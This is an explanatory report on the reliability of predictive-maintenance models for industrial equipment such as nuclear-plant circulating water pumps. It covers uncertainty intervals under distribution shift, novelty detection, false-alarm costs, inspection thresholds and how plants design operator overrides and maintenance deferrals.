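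The turbofan model learns how noisy the data are, but this does not enable it to detect conditions missing from its training data. Its intervals may therefore stay narrow when an engine develops an unfamiliar fault. The paper sensibly recommends immediate inspection when a critical forecast is uncertain. It also suggests deferring maintenance when a forecast has low uncertainty and leaves enough margin, but this is safe only if a separate check confirms that the engine resembles the training data.

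*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. On familiar data, conformal 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. On data outside the training conditions, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. The researchers detected no systematic difference in the methods' rankings on this data, and tuning on the original data did not consistently help.

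Coverage depended on how the data had changed. It averaged 46% in the five datasets where an input such as ship speed went beyond its training range. In the other two, the readings stayed mostly in familiar ranges, but a new engine fault or a sensor's first winter in service changed what they meant. Coverage there averaged 81%, still well short of 95%.

The way developers hold back data also matters. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated one conformal method on whole engines, its intervals covered 96% of values for new engines. When they calibrated it on random rows, so that the same engine appeared in both training and calibration data, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals were also narrower, so they looked more precise. Salem's records pose the same problem, since one episode of fouling can produce hundreds of hourly records. The plant should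 hold back whole pumps or whole episodes.

An operator can't rely on the width of a prediction interval as a warning. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the strength of steel, and its 90% intervals covered only 37.6% of values from a new data source. Across its tests, coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, while the average width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals.

### The Idaho novelty study

Novelty detection checks whether current readings resemble the training data. In a 2023 report, Walker and colleagues tested it on three and a half years of data from a condensate pump, which moves water from the condenser back towards the boiler or reactor. The models predicted the motor's winding temperature from the temperature difference between the water intake and outlet, two bearing temperatures, the motor current, the week of the year and the pump's health status.

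The researchers trained the models only on records with a temperature difference of 15 °F or less and tested them on 972 records outside that range. They measured every variable in standard deviations of the training data so that no variable dominated because of its units.

For each test record, the method finds the nearest training record by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, then takes the largest difference between the two records on any single variable, known as the Chebyshev distance. If the records differed by 1 standard deviation in motor current and 6 in temperature difference, the distance would be 6. This measure is easy to explain to an operator because it identifies the reading that differs most from the training record.

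They also tried an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual records end up alone after fewer splits. It flagged 94% of the test records as unusual, and the ones it missed were all fairly close to the training data. The test did not measure false alarms, because it contained no familiar records.

The models were a random forest and three versions of support vector regression, which fits a line or curve while ignoring small errors. The table shows how often the true temperature fell inside each model's 95% interval.

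| Distance from nearest training record | Random forest | Linear | Polynomial | Radial basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 43% | 35% | 53% | 18% |
| 5–10 | 11% | 5% | 99% | 14% |
| 10–15 | 25% | 12% | 100% | 8% |
| Over 15 | 4% | 12% | 100% | 0% |

The random forest's errors generally grew with distance. The linear model behaved similarly and tended to predict temperatures that were too high. The polynomial model extrapolated badly, and its intervals reached 100% coverage only because they were too wide to use. The radial basis model was the most misleading, because it gave almost the same default temperature for the furthest records, with fairly narrow intervals.

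Walker and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence is not enough evidence for a decision. The results support this, but they probably overstate how much of the problem is due to distance from the training data. The intervals for the three support vector models reflected only disagreement among 100 versions of the model. They left out measurement noise, so they might have been too narrow even on familiar data, and the table has no familiar-data figures for comparison. Even the closest band extends to five standard deviations, so a plant should not treat "0–5" as a safe range.

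### Why a model can be confident and far from its data

A classifier learns a boundary between healthy and faulty readings, and its confidence often rises with distance from that boundary. Suppose a simple logistic model gives a 50% probability of fouling at a temperature difference of 16 °F and 88% at 18 °F. It then gives more than 99.99% at 30 °F, even if the plant has never recorded such a value. The reading might come from a broken thermometer, but the formula cannot represent that possibility.

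Models built from decision trees fail differently, because they keep giving the same answer beyond the last threshold they learned. Lawal and colleagues trained such models on buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% and tested them at 40%. Two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not shift either, and coverage for all the tree-based methods was 4% or less.

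Combining several neural networks helps somewhat, because networks trained from different starting points often disagree on unfamiliar data. In the same benchmark, their combined intervals tended to widen where errors were larger, but not by enough, and they contained the true value only 60% of the time.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the readings, or in what they mean for the equipment's condition. Software can detect the first kind without knowing whether the recommendations were right. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a score for how unusual a new reading is:

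p = (1 + past errors at least as large as the new one) ÷ (1 + all past errors).

If only one of 99 past errors was at least as large as the new one, p is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. A single low p may be due to chance, but a run of them suggests something has changed.

The second kind of drift is harder to detect. In Lawal and colleagues' example of an air-quality sensor, at most 1.6% of the winter data for any input fell outside the earlier range, so range checks would have found little. Yet the coverage of one method's 95% intervals stayed between 69% and 74% from December to March. Only comparison with a reference instrument revealed the problem.

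A plant can make a similar comparison by tracking how often true values fall inside the intervals. VIPER forecasts each pump signal over the next 24 hours with a 95% band, so the plant can check those forecasts the next day. Forecasts of remaining useful life are harder to check because technicians usually clean the waterbox before it reaches the limit, so nobody learns when it would have reached it. The plant can still record how much fouling the technicians found.

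Some newer systems adapt automatically. The method in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates the diagnostic model with live readings that appear reliable. The paper reports better accuracy on real gearbox and motor data. On safety-critical equipment, however, these updates could lead the model to treat a slowly developing fault as normal. Developers should test each update before it affects recommendations.

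### Checking the sensors

Simple checks can catch many sensor faults before the model uses the data. Software can reject impossible values and flag a reading that stays exactly constant or jumps faster than the machine could change. It can also compare related signals. In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, a motor's winding and inboard bearing temperatures were about 100 degrees apart but rose and fell together. If only one of them jumps, a technician should check its sensor, though a real bearing fault could also cause this.

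The comparison has to use independent evidence. At Salem, each waterbox connects to more than one pump, so the outlet temperature reflects water from several pumps. One bad thermometer may therefore make two pumps show the same suspicious temperature difference. A hand reading of inlet pressure is a better check.

### Abstention and fallback

If the checks fail, the model can abstain from giving a recommendation. One method that Lawal and colleagues tested gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one and abstains when there are too few. It withheld a forecast for 98% of points in the five datasets that required extrapolation. For engines with the unfamiliar fault, it abstained in 37% of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 97% of the rest. But it also gave forecasts for 3% of the points in a dataset on the strength of concrete, and its intervals contained the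 true value for only 67% of those. An answer from a model that can abstain is therefore not necessarily safe to use.

Abstention leaves the operator with the decision. A plant needs to agree in advance on what happens next, and the fallback should never be simply to keep running without monitoring. For the circulating water pump, the arrangements might be:

| Problem | What the display shows | Who is told | Fallback |
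|---|---|---|---|
| Required sensor fails | "No valid data", the sensor's name and its last good reading | Operator and instrument technician | Hand readings every shift until repair |
| Readings are far from the training data | "Outside tested range", with the reading that is furthest out | Analyst and operator | Fixed alarm limits and an inspection |
| Interval is too wide to choose a date | Earliest likely date, shown before the central forecast | Operator | Plan for the earliest date or take another measurement |
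| Repair may have shifted the baseline | "Baseline under review" and the repair date | Analyst and operator | Hand readings until engineers approve a new baseline |
| Coverage falls across several pumps | "Model under review" on every affected pump | All affected operators and the developers | Return to scheduled inspections |

VIPER's display shows the diagnosis, the model's confidence and the novelty-detection result together, so an operator can see when a confident diagnosis is based on unfamiliar data. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a display for the machines that move railway points. It shows the type of anomaly and a confidence level beside the raw signal. Both designs let staff compare the model's output with evidence they already know how to read. However, if readings are far outside the tested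 range, the display should remove the confidence figure, since operators may give more weight to "99% fouling" in large type than to a small warning next to it.

### The cost of too many warnings

Even an accurate check produces many false warnings if it runs often enough. Suppose software checks Salem's 12 circulating water pumps every hour and wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings. This check alone would produce about three false warnings a day, or 20 a week. Operators who find nothing wrong each time will probably start to dismiss the warnings. If they act on every warning, they create unnecessary work. Oldfield and colleagues also cite research showing that false positives can make faulty maintenance more likely.

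Raising the threshold reduces false warnings but delays real ones. A better first step is to combine warnings that share a cause, so that one failed thermometer produces one message instead of a separate alert for each pump and model. If a fault develops over weeks, as fouling usually does, the software can also wait until the problem has lasted several hours before warning the operator, but it should warn immediately when a required sensor stops working.

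Plants should record how often the model abstains and what staff find when they investigate. If it abstains every summer because the river is warmer than in the training data, the operator doesn't need the same warning every day. The developers need to collect summer data and retest the model. Until they do, the plant should schedule summer inspections without it.

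## Deciding whether to follow a recommendation

A model can raise false alarms and miss faults even within its tested range. For each recommendation, the operator has to judge whether a fault is likely enough to justify acting. That depends on how common the fault is, how much an inspection would cost, and how serious a failure would be.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a plant collects 10,000 component-weeks of data, where one component-week is one pump monitored for one week. A fault is present in 50 of them. The model detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the healthy weeks.

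| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alerts, about 18%, correspond to real faults. Healthy weeks outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

Tests on data with many faults hide this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* reports 24 true alerts and 3 false ones for 100 simulated engines, 25 of which needed work, so 89% of the alerts were real. With the same error rates, the pump model would give 48 true alerts and 398 false ones, so only 11% would be real.

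### When an inspection pays

Suppose an inspection costs $5,000 and a failure costs $500,000. If an inspection always finds the fault in time, it pays whenever

probability of a fault × cost of failure > cost of inspection.

The action threshold is therefore 5,000 ÷ 500,000, or 1%. An alert with an 18% chance of being real is far above that, so each one deserves an inspection even though most are false. Inspecting after all 244 alerts costs $1.22 million and prevents failures that would have cost $22.5 million. If the model gives a calibrated probability for each alert, the operator can compare that with the threshold instead of using the 18% average.

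In the weeks without an alert, the chance of a fault is 5 in 9,756, or 0.05%. That is too low to justify an inspection unless someone has other evidence. The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the observation is in a faulty pump than in a healthy one:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a fault in a silent week are 5 to 9,751, and the 1% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. An engineer's observation therefore needs a likelihood ratio of about 20 to justify an added-maintenance override. A rattle that occurs in 60% of faulty pumps and 3% of healthy ones would just meet that requirement. If the rattle also occurred in 20% of healthy pumps, its ratio would be only 3, which is too low.

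Rejecting an alert requires evidence of similar strength. The odds of a fault after an alert are 45 to 199, so bringing the probability below 1% takes an observation about 22 times likelier in a healthy pump than in a faulty one. An operator's impression that the pump sounds fine is rarely that strong. The observation must also be independent of the model's data, so checking a second screen that shows the same thermometer doesn't change the odds.

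### When the inspection is risky or the failure can kill

Opening a machine can introduce a fault. If that fault leads to the same kind of failure, the threshold becomes

threshold = (cost of inspection ÷ cost of failure) + chance that the inspection causes a failure.

If one inspection in 200 causes a failure, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.5%. Alerts still justify an inspection, but an engineer's observation in a week without an alert now needs a likelihood ratio of about 30 to justify one. If one inspection in five caused a failure, the threshold would be 21%, and the average alert would no longer justify opening the pump.

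If the failure could kill someone and the plant values the total harm at $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%, assuming inspections are harmless. The probability of failure exceeds that even in weeks without an alert, so the plant should inspect every pump every week. The model could prompt extra inspections, but the absence of an alert would never justify skipping one.

The answer reverses if one inspection in 200 causes the deadly failure. The threshold is then 0.51%, and inspecting every week would do more harm than good. As the cost of failure rises, the price of the inspection stops mattering, and the operator is comparing the risk of leaving the machine alone with the risk of opening it. A plant with dangerous equipment therefore needs to record how often its maintenance introduces faults, and it should also count any danger to the technician.

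### Where a fixed limit decides

A cost calculation applies only to choices that the rules leave open. If a part has a mandatory replacement limit, the calculation can justify replacing it before the limit but never after, even if waiting would cost less according to the calculation.

One reason is that the probabilities for rare faults are uncertain. The 0.05% in the example is based on only five missed faults, and five more would double it. Another reason is that the company that saves the cost of an inspection may not be the one that bears the harm.

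A maintenance decision usually leaves time to ask the responsible engineers or the regulator to reassess a regulatory limit, so the operator has little reason to decide alone to exceed it. Oldfield and colleagues object that regulatory limits can prevent normal operation, but their case for exceeding those limits is strongest in an emergency.

### When to take another measurement

Sometimes the best response to a recommendation is to collect more evidence. The value of information is the amount a decision-maker can expect to save by seeing that evidence before choosing.

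Walker and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 report with a decision tree for a circulating water pump. The tree uses synthetic costs of 500 for preventive maintenance, 100 for predictive maintenance, 1,000 for recovering from fouling and 10 for doing nothing to a healthy pump. Before any extra monitoring, the model assigns 40% confidence to "healthy" and 60% to "fouling", and each diagnosis is right 80% of the time.

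- **After a "healthy" diagnosis:** Preventive maintenance costs 500. Continuing to run costs 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10 = 208 on average.
- **After a "fouling" diagnosis:** Predictive maintenance costs 100. Continuing costs 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 10 = 802 on average.

Taking the cheaper option each time gives an expected cost of 0.4 × 208 + 0.6 × 100 = 143.2. In the report's second case, new monitoring raises the confidence in "healthy" to 80% and makes both diagnoses more reliable. The expected cost falls to 107.2, a saving of 36. Walker and colleagues give a saving of 127.1 because they add the costs of both options at each branch, although their formula uses only the better one.

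Calculating the value of the monitoring requires averaging over every possible result, because nobody knows the result before taking the measurement. Even 36 is not that value, since it reflects a single favourable result.

For example, suppose a hand reading of inlet pressure is high in 90% of fouled pumps and 10% of clean ones. After a "healthy" diagnosis, a high reading raises the chance of fouling from 20% to 69%, so preventive maintenance becomes the cheaper choice. A normal reading lowers the chance to 3%, and the pump can keep running. Using the reading lowers the average cost from 208 to 157, so it is worth taking if it costs less than 51.

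After a "fouling" diagnosis, the same reading has no value because it would not change the decision. Even a normal result leaves a 31% chance of fouling, and predictive maintenance, which costs 100, is still cheaper than continuing to run. Similarly, in the earlier example of the $5,000 inspection, a normal result from a check of this quality would lower the probability after an alert from 18% to about 2.5%. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the operator should go straight to the inspection.

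An operator should therefore ask what they would do after each possible result of the measurement. Taking it only uses up time unless the result could change what they do and will arrive before the last date for arranging the work.

### How false alerts weaken the response to true ones

The cost formula assumes that operators keep responding to alarms. In the pump example, inspections would be worth their cost even if the model raised false alarms in 44% of healthy weeks, but few maintenance teams would keep opening healthy pumps at that rate.

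The limit can also be much stricter if responding to an alarm is expensive. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this limit for software that monitors robots and intervenes when a task seems to be failing. In one test, the alarms would have been worth using only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains how false alarms weaken operators' responses. Designers set alarm thresholds low so that the system misses few critical events, but most alarms then turn out to be false. Operators trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

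The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed. In one of its own experiments, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls the effect "still debatable" for weather warnings. It also cites research in which the actual share of false alarms did not predict the share that people perceived, so a plant can't infer its operators' trust from the model's statistics alone.

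The number of alarms may matter as much as their accuracy. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers who used default alarm thresholds with 15 who used thresholds fitted to the patient. The group with fitted thresholds had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested alarm prioritisation in a simulated chemical plant, mostly with engineering students. Prioritisation reduced errors in a scenario with a flood of alarms but not in two simpler ones. Neither experiment isolated the effect of false alarms.

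In one extreme case, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*, the crew of a fishing boat off Scotland switched off its flooding alarm because false alarms kept waking them. The boat flooded in April 2016, and three of them drowned.

A plant should therefore consider how operators are likely to respond when it chooses a model's alert threshold. If operators got so tired of the 244 alerts that they acted on only half of them, they would catch about 22 of the 50 faults. A stricter setting that detected 80% of faults, with false alarms in 0.5% of healthy weeks, would give 40 true alerts and about 50 false ones. If operators acted on all of these, they would catch 40 faults, even though the model would miss more faults than at the first setting.

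### False-alert rates at airlines and plants

Public data from real equipment is scarce. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, report that less than 20% of condition-monitoring alarms in process plants are informative. They interviewed analysts at two large Swedish companies and an equipment supplier, but they don't explain how the figure was measured. The analysts particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors. The problem may be worse in hospitals, since *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false-alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems.

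The best airline data come from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*. They tested models on 71,451 commercial flights, using maintenance records to date faults in the bleed-air system, which supplies pressurised air on board. The models had to pick out the 100 flights before each fault. The researchers consider flagging 10% of those flights enough warning to plan maintenance. At that level, 60% of the best classifier's alerts were correct on average, with a range of 29% to 100% across nine combinations of aircraft and fault.

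For the best model trained only on normal flights, 23% of alerts were correct. That is barely better than chance, because about 19% of the flights in the data came shortly before a fault. That share of flights would be much lower in normal service. If it were 1%, about 6% of the best classifier's alerts would be correct, assuming its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

The test was also easier than real service because Lin and colleagues left out the period from 500 to 100 flights before each fault, when the early signs are ambiguous, and because the training data included earlier flights leading up to the same faults. In their examples of errors, one model gave high confidence to a false alarm and a low fault probability to a real fault, so operators could not have used confidence to tell good alerts from bad ones.

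Suppliers publish more flattering numbers. Honeywell's *Moving beyond the hype of predictive maintenance* advertises "99 percent predictive accuracy" for its service for auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply power on the ground. Accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare. The invented pump model is right in 98% of component-weeks even though 82% of its alerts are false, and a model that never raised an alert would be right in 99.5%. Honeywell also reports a no-fault-found rate of 1.5%, which would be more informative than accuracy if it covered every unit that airlines removed because of an alert. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft* describes a service tested on more than 600,000 flights, but Safran's announcement gave no figures on reduced delays or downtime.

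Sindewald, Latini and Rice (2025), who all work for Boeing, say in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* that the industry has no standard for managing alerts from creation to retirement, and that companies often measure performance too early or never. They propose ranking alerts by how often airlines act on them, and calculating how often alerts are correct only for the lowest-ranked ones. This takes less work than checking every alert, but a false alert that every airline acted on would rank high and so would not be checked.

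The advice on retiring old alerts is more convincing. After a supplier redesigned a cooling-air valve on the 737 MAX, alerts for the original fault became obsolete on the modified valves. Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that have reported the change. An airline that forgets to report it may keep receiving alerts about a fault its valves no longer have.

### Good and weak reasons to override

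An operator may have information about the pump that the model lacks, such as a recent repair or a shock. Oldfield and colleagues add that engineers can weigh maintenance against operating conditions, safety consequences, cost and effort. Some of this knowledge bears on how likely a fault is, and some on the consequences of acting or waiting.

| Reason | Weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "A technician fitted a new thermometer yesterday, and a hand reading disagrees with it." | Strong | The model lacks this evidence, and anyone can check it. |
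| "Something heavy hit the pump last night." | Strong, for an added inspection | Sudden damage may not show in the trend yet. |
| "A tested spare can take over." | Strong, if nobody is at risk | If a failure then costs only $20,000, the threshold rises to 25%, above the 18% for an average alert. |
| "The manufacturer's model agrees with me." | Depends | It adds little if both models use the same sensor. |
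| "We can't spare the pump this week." | Weak alone | It makes the inspection more expensive but is no evidence that the pump is healthy. |
| "The last three alerts were false." | Weak | The 18% already allows for this. |
| "I've ignored this alert for years." | Weak | Faults are rare, so the operator may have been lucky. |

Three false alerts in a row are not unusual when 82% of alerts are false, since any three will all be false 54% of the time. Twenty in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, which is a good reason to have someone check the sensor and the model, but not to ignore the next alert before that check is done.

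Experience is most reliable when an engineer has seen many similar cases and learned how each one ended. Engineers seldom get this experience with rare faults. If a fault is present in 0.5% of weeks, independently from one week to the next, someone who watches a single pump for four years has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it. An operator who dismisses alerts without opening the pump learns that an alert was real only if the pump fails. The judgment of a technician who has opened 40 such pumps should therefore carry more weight than that of a manager who has postponed 40 inspections.

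## Designing the override

Operators who have a good reason to reject a recommendation need a way to do so. The plant has to decide what operators may change, who must agree, how long the change lasts and what protects the equipment in the meantime. Laws that require an override, such as the EU AI Act, leave nearly all of these decisions to the plant.

### What operators can change

Herrmann sorts interventions in AI-based decisions into six levels, according to the mental effort they take. Applied to the circulating water pump, they might look like this:

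| Level | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the advice until new information arrives or a deadline passes | Hold the cleaning until Thursday's pressure reading |
| 2 | Changes the decision in this case | Clean the waterbox at night instead |
| 3 | Changes the data, threshold or rule for this case | Rerun the diagnosis without a suspect thermometer |
| 4 | Changes a threshold or rule to see what happens | Raise the alert threshold and compare the results |
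| 5 | Changes a threshold or rule for certain future cases | Lower the threshold for next spring's grass season |
| 6 | Changes several linked cases and allows for side effects | Reschedule three pumps so that enough stay in service |

The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann has not tested them on users. They are also a poor guide to risk. Rejecting an alert takes the least effort but may leave a failing machine in service. Lowering a threshold for a month takes more thought, but it mostly leads to extra inspections. A plant should therefore assign override authority according to what could go wrong.

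All six levels are temporary, and the model resumes its normal role afterwards. Herrmann calls a permanent change a reconfiguration, and suggests considering one when people keep making the same intervention. For example, if operators reject the same alert every August, the developers should fix the model.

In the four VIPER test cases that Walker and colleagues describe, the majority vote was right three times, but the most confident model's answer was right all four times. The novelty check flagged all four cases as unlike the training data, including the healthy pump. An operator might reasonably want to change the voting rule and mute the novelty warning. Either change would affect every pump, so the developers should test it on many more cases first.

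### Ignoring an alert as an experiment

In Herrmann's example, an operator who has a spare ready and ignores a pump alert to test the prediction is making a level 4 intervention. The operator could also raise the threshold for pressure fluctuations, then check whether past alerts that proved correct would still have appeared.

The cost of the experiment depends on the consequences of a failure. In the earlier inspection example, 18% of alerts were real and an inspection cost $5,000. If a spare limits the cost of a failure to $20,000, ignoring an alert costs about $3,700 on average, which is less than inspecting. Without a spare, a failure costs $500,000, and ignoring an alert costs about $92,000 on average. If the failure could kill someone and the plant values the harm at $50 million, the average cost is $9.2 million. The people at risk also may not know about the experiment.

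One ignored alert also teaches the operator very little, because the pump will probably survive whether or not the model is any good.

For dangerous equipment, technicians can open the machine to check whether the model was right, but opening it can introduce a fault. Replaying past cases with a different threshold carries no physical risk, but it can only test the model against faults that somebody found, so a good result doesn't prove that the new threshold is safe.

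### Adding maintenance and postponing it

An override that adds maintenance costs money and may introduce a fault, but it leaves the model's other protection in place. One authorised person should be able to order it. If the work takes equipment out of service, that person also has to check what equipment remains in service. At Salem, the control room would need to confirm that enough pumps are running.

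An override that defers recommended maintenance removes a protection if the model was right. This matters most where the model has replaced scheduled inspections, because the alert may have been the last chance to find the fault.

Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, also treats stopping and continuing differently. Its *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025) says the person in charge of an installation must shut equipment down at once, without waiting for a formal assessment, if they judge that a failed safety control has raised the risk beyond what the installation's safety case allows. Continuing to run the equipment requires an assessment, extra protection and approval.

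### Practice in other industries

Process plants sometimes have to bypass an automatic safety device, for example to test it. US offshore rules, in the eCFR's *§ 250.869 General platform operations*, allow this only temporarily, for start-up, maintenance or testing. Staff may bypass only the minimum number of devices and must flag each one. Until the device is back in service, someone must monitor the readings and be able to shut in production if they become abnormal. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, has similar requirements. According to an extract published by Schneider Electric, staff must know the maximum time allowed in bypass, and the plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis finds the substitute protection adequate.

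The oil company Chevron prohibits bypassing critical protections to maintain production in abnormal conditions or to postpone a protective device's own inspection. This rule is also useful for maintenance models, because deferring maintenance is most tempting when there is pressure to keep producing.

Airlines can fly with certain broken items if an approved minimum equipment list covers them. EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) sets standard repair limits of 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day of discovery, with special conditions for some items. Staff log the defect and, where applicable, put a placard near the control. The crew must accept the aircraft in that state. In Britain, the CAA's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list* lets an airline with an approved procedure extend most of these limits once, by no more than the original period. The airline may do so only when events beyond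 its control have prevented the repair, and it must notify the regulator.

Nuclear plants train staff in conservative decision-making. Staff who are unsure of the plant's condition assume the worse possibility and choose the safer action, even if it lowers output. In the 1994 grass event at Salem, that would probably have meant shutting the reactor down by hand early on. For maintenance, the principle favours acting on a doubtful alert, though the safer action is sometimes to reduce load or switch to a spare rather than open the machine.

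These practices can't be used unchanged for model alerts. A bypassed device is certainly out of service, and an airline usually knows that a deferred item is broken. A model's alert only indicates that a fault is more likely, and most alerts may be false. At the rates in the earlier example, a plant with 1,000 monitored machines would get about 24 alerts a week, and requiring a full bypass permit for each rejected alert would overwhelm the staff.

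### Conditions for a deferral

A second approver makes it harder for one person under pressure to keep a faulty machine running, but only if the approver really checks. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that rushed approvers can slip into a "seems OK to proceed" attitude. It also lists an accident at Sterigenics involving a poorly trained approver and a lack of substitute protection. Requiring two signatures can even reduce safety if each person relies on the other to check. The second approver should therefore look at the readings before seeing the operator's reason.

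NOPSEMA recommends matching the level of approval to the risk. For a fouling alert on a pump with a tested spare, the operator's decision is enough. If a failure could injure someone, a qualified engineer who isn't responsible for production targets should also agree.

The operator should always give a written reason for overriding a recommendation. One sentence can be enough for a minor case. For a serious case, NOPSEMA's approach is to consider the strongest protection first, starting with a shutdown, and to record why the team rejected it. This makes it harder to write a justification for a decision already made.

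Every deferral also needs an expiry date. In the earlier example, the forecast interval was 21 to 39 days and the cleaning needs 10 days, so the deferral must end within 11 days. If the operator only wants to check a thermometer, the deferral should end when that check is due, which may be much sooner.

NOPSEMA discourages "re-setting the clock" by renewing a deferral, and deferrals for the pump could follow aviation's limit of one extension. The software should also keep the date of the first alert, so that a fault that has been waiting for two months doesn't look like a new one. The CAA's *AMC1 ML.A.403(d) Aircraft defects* has the same safeguard for deferred aircraft defects that miss their next maintenance event.

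Interim monitoring must use evidence independent of the disputed reading. For example, if a temperature alert is in doubt, operators could take inlet pressure readings by hand. NOPSEMA considers human monitoring a last resort because people fail more often than automatic controls, so human monitoring is a weak substitute where a fault could become dangerous within minutes.

The stop condition is a reading that ends the deferral early. Suppose the temperature difference is 3 °F below its limit and rising by 0.1 °F a day. If faster fouling could raise that rate to 0.2 °F a day, the difference could rise by 2 °F during the 10 days of preparation and cleaning. The operator should therefore start arranging the work once the difference has risen by 1 °F, even if the expiry date is a week away.

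Someone also needs to review all the deferrals together. Postponing the cleaning of one pump may be reasonable, but postponing three could leave a Salem unit short of reliable pumps when grass arrives. The failures would not be independent, because the same grass affects every pump.

### Too much friction

These conditions make it harder to reject advice, whether it is good or bad. Herrmann points out that if restarting is slow and expensive, people avoid an emergency stop and let the process run or find a workaround. Similarly, an operator who needs three signatures to reject a false alarm may send technicians to open a healthy pump instead.

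The plant can make overrides easier to use by working through the difficult decisions in advance. NOPSEMA recommends planning for foreseeable failures while there is less time and production pressure. For the pumps, engineers could agree that an operator may, on their own authority, postpone a cleaning for up to four days to check a sensor, provided that inlet pressure is normal and no other pump on the unit has a deferred cleaning. The software can fill in the readings, dates and model version, so the operator only has to write the reason.

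Requiring approval to defer recommended maintenance is worthwhile for equipment that can kill, but the plant should check how long approvals take. If operators often accept recommendations they doubt because nobody is available to approve a deferral, the procedure is causing over-reliance.

### Response times and defaults

The approval procedure has to fit within the time the operator has to decide. Suppose a bearing fault has a P-F interval of 48 hours, the software detects it after 4 hours, and the repair takes 30. That leaves 14 hours to decide. If the second approver works only on weekdays, the time to decide on a Friday night alert will run out before anyone can approve a deferral. The procedure therefore needs a named deputy, or a rule that the operator goes ahead with the repair or shuts the machine down if no approver is available.

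The plant also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a recommendation. If nothing happens, the work is deferred without an approver, a reason or an expiry date. The trade news site Energy Voice reports a similar case from a North Sea inspection. Work to replace pumps critical to a crane had slipped because another installation needed the pumps first, and the company had not formally deferred the work, although it had classed it as safety-critical.

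For the circulating water pump, a sensible default would be to remind the operator after two days and alert the shift manager after four. If there is still no answer, the software reserves a cleaning slot before the last safe date. It should not take the pump out of service by itself, because the control room may need the pump. For equipment that could endanger people if it kept running, the default should be a shutdown or another safe state that engineers have agreed in advance.

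### Reversal and return to scheduled maintenance

An operator should be able to cancel a deferral and restore the original work order at any time without permission. Once the plant has a reason to suspect a fault, cancelling an added inspection should meet the same conditions as a deferral. The model should keep running in the background during an override so that staff can see whether its advice changes.

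Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant to avoid unwanted braking and then forget to switch it on again. The proposed solution is a button that pauses the assistant for a set time. AIChE similarly recommends timers that restore bypassed protections after start-up. However, a timer could reactivate a maintenance model before the problem that led to its suspension is fixed. If engineers suspended the model because of a broken thermometer, it should stay suspended until someone has repaired the thermometer and tested the output. Scheduled inspections must resume automatically to restore protection.

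Returning to the old schedule is harder if the plant has relied on the model for years. Suppose technicians used to clean each of Salem's 12 waterboxes every 8 weeks, and the model has stretched this to 16. If the cleanings are evenly spread, about six pumps are overdue when the model goes offline. A team that can clean two a week needs three weeks to clean those six, and others come due in the meantime. The plant should therefore keep the old schedule up to date, including the date of each pump's last inspection, and have enough staff and parts to return to it. It can clean the pumps with the worst hand readings first.

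### Protection from blame

According to Herrmann, many employees will dare to reject an AI system's maintenance request only if their organisation backs such decisions. Walker and colleagues similarly consider that nuclear plants can sustain their use of AI only if people can speak up without fear of punishment (psychological safety).

Some reasonable deferrals will go wrong. If operators defer 100 alerts that each have a 1% chance of being real, there is a 63% chance that at least one involves a real fault. If the plant punishes the operator who deferred that alert, others will learn to accept every recommendation. Managers should judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time, and apply the same standard when an accepted recommendation turns out to be wrong. Operators who hid a reading or skipped the agreed monitoring shouldn't get this protection.

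### Overrides as training data

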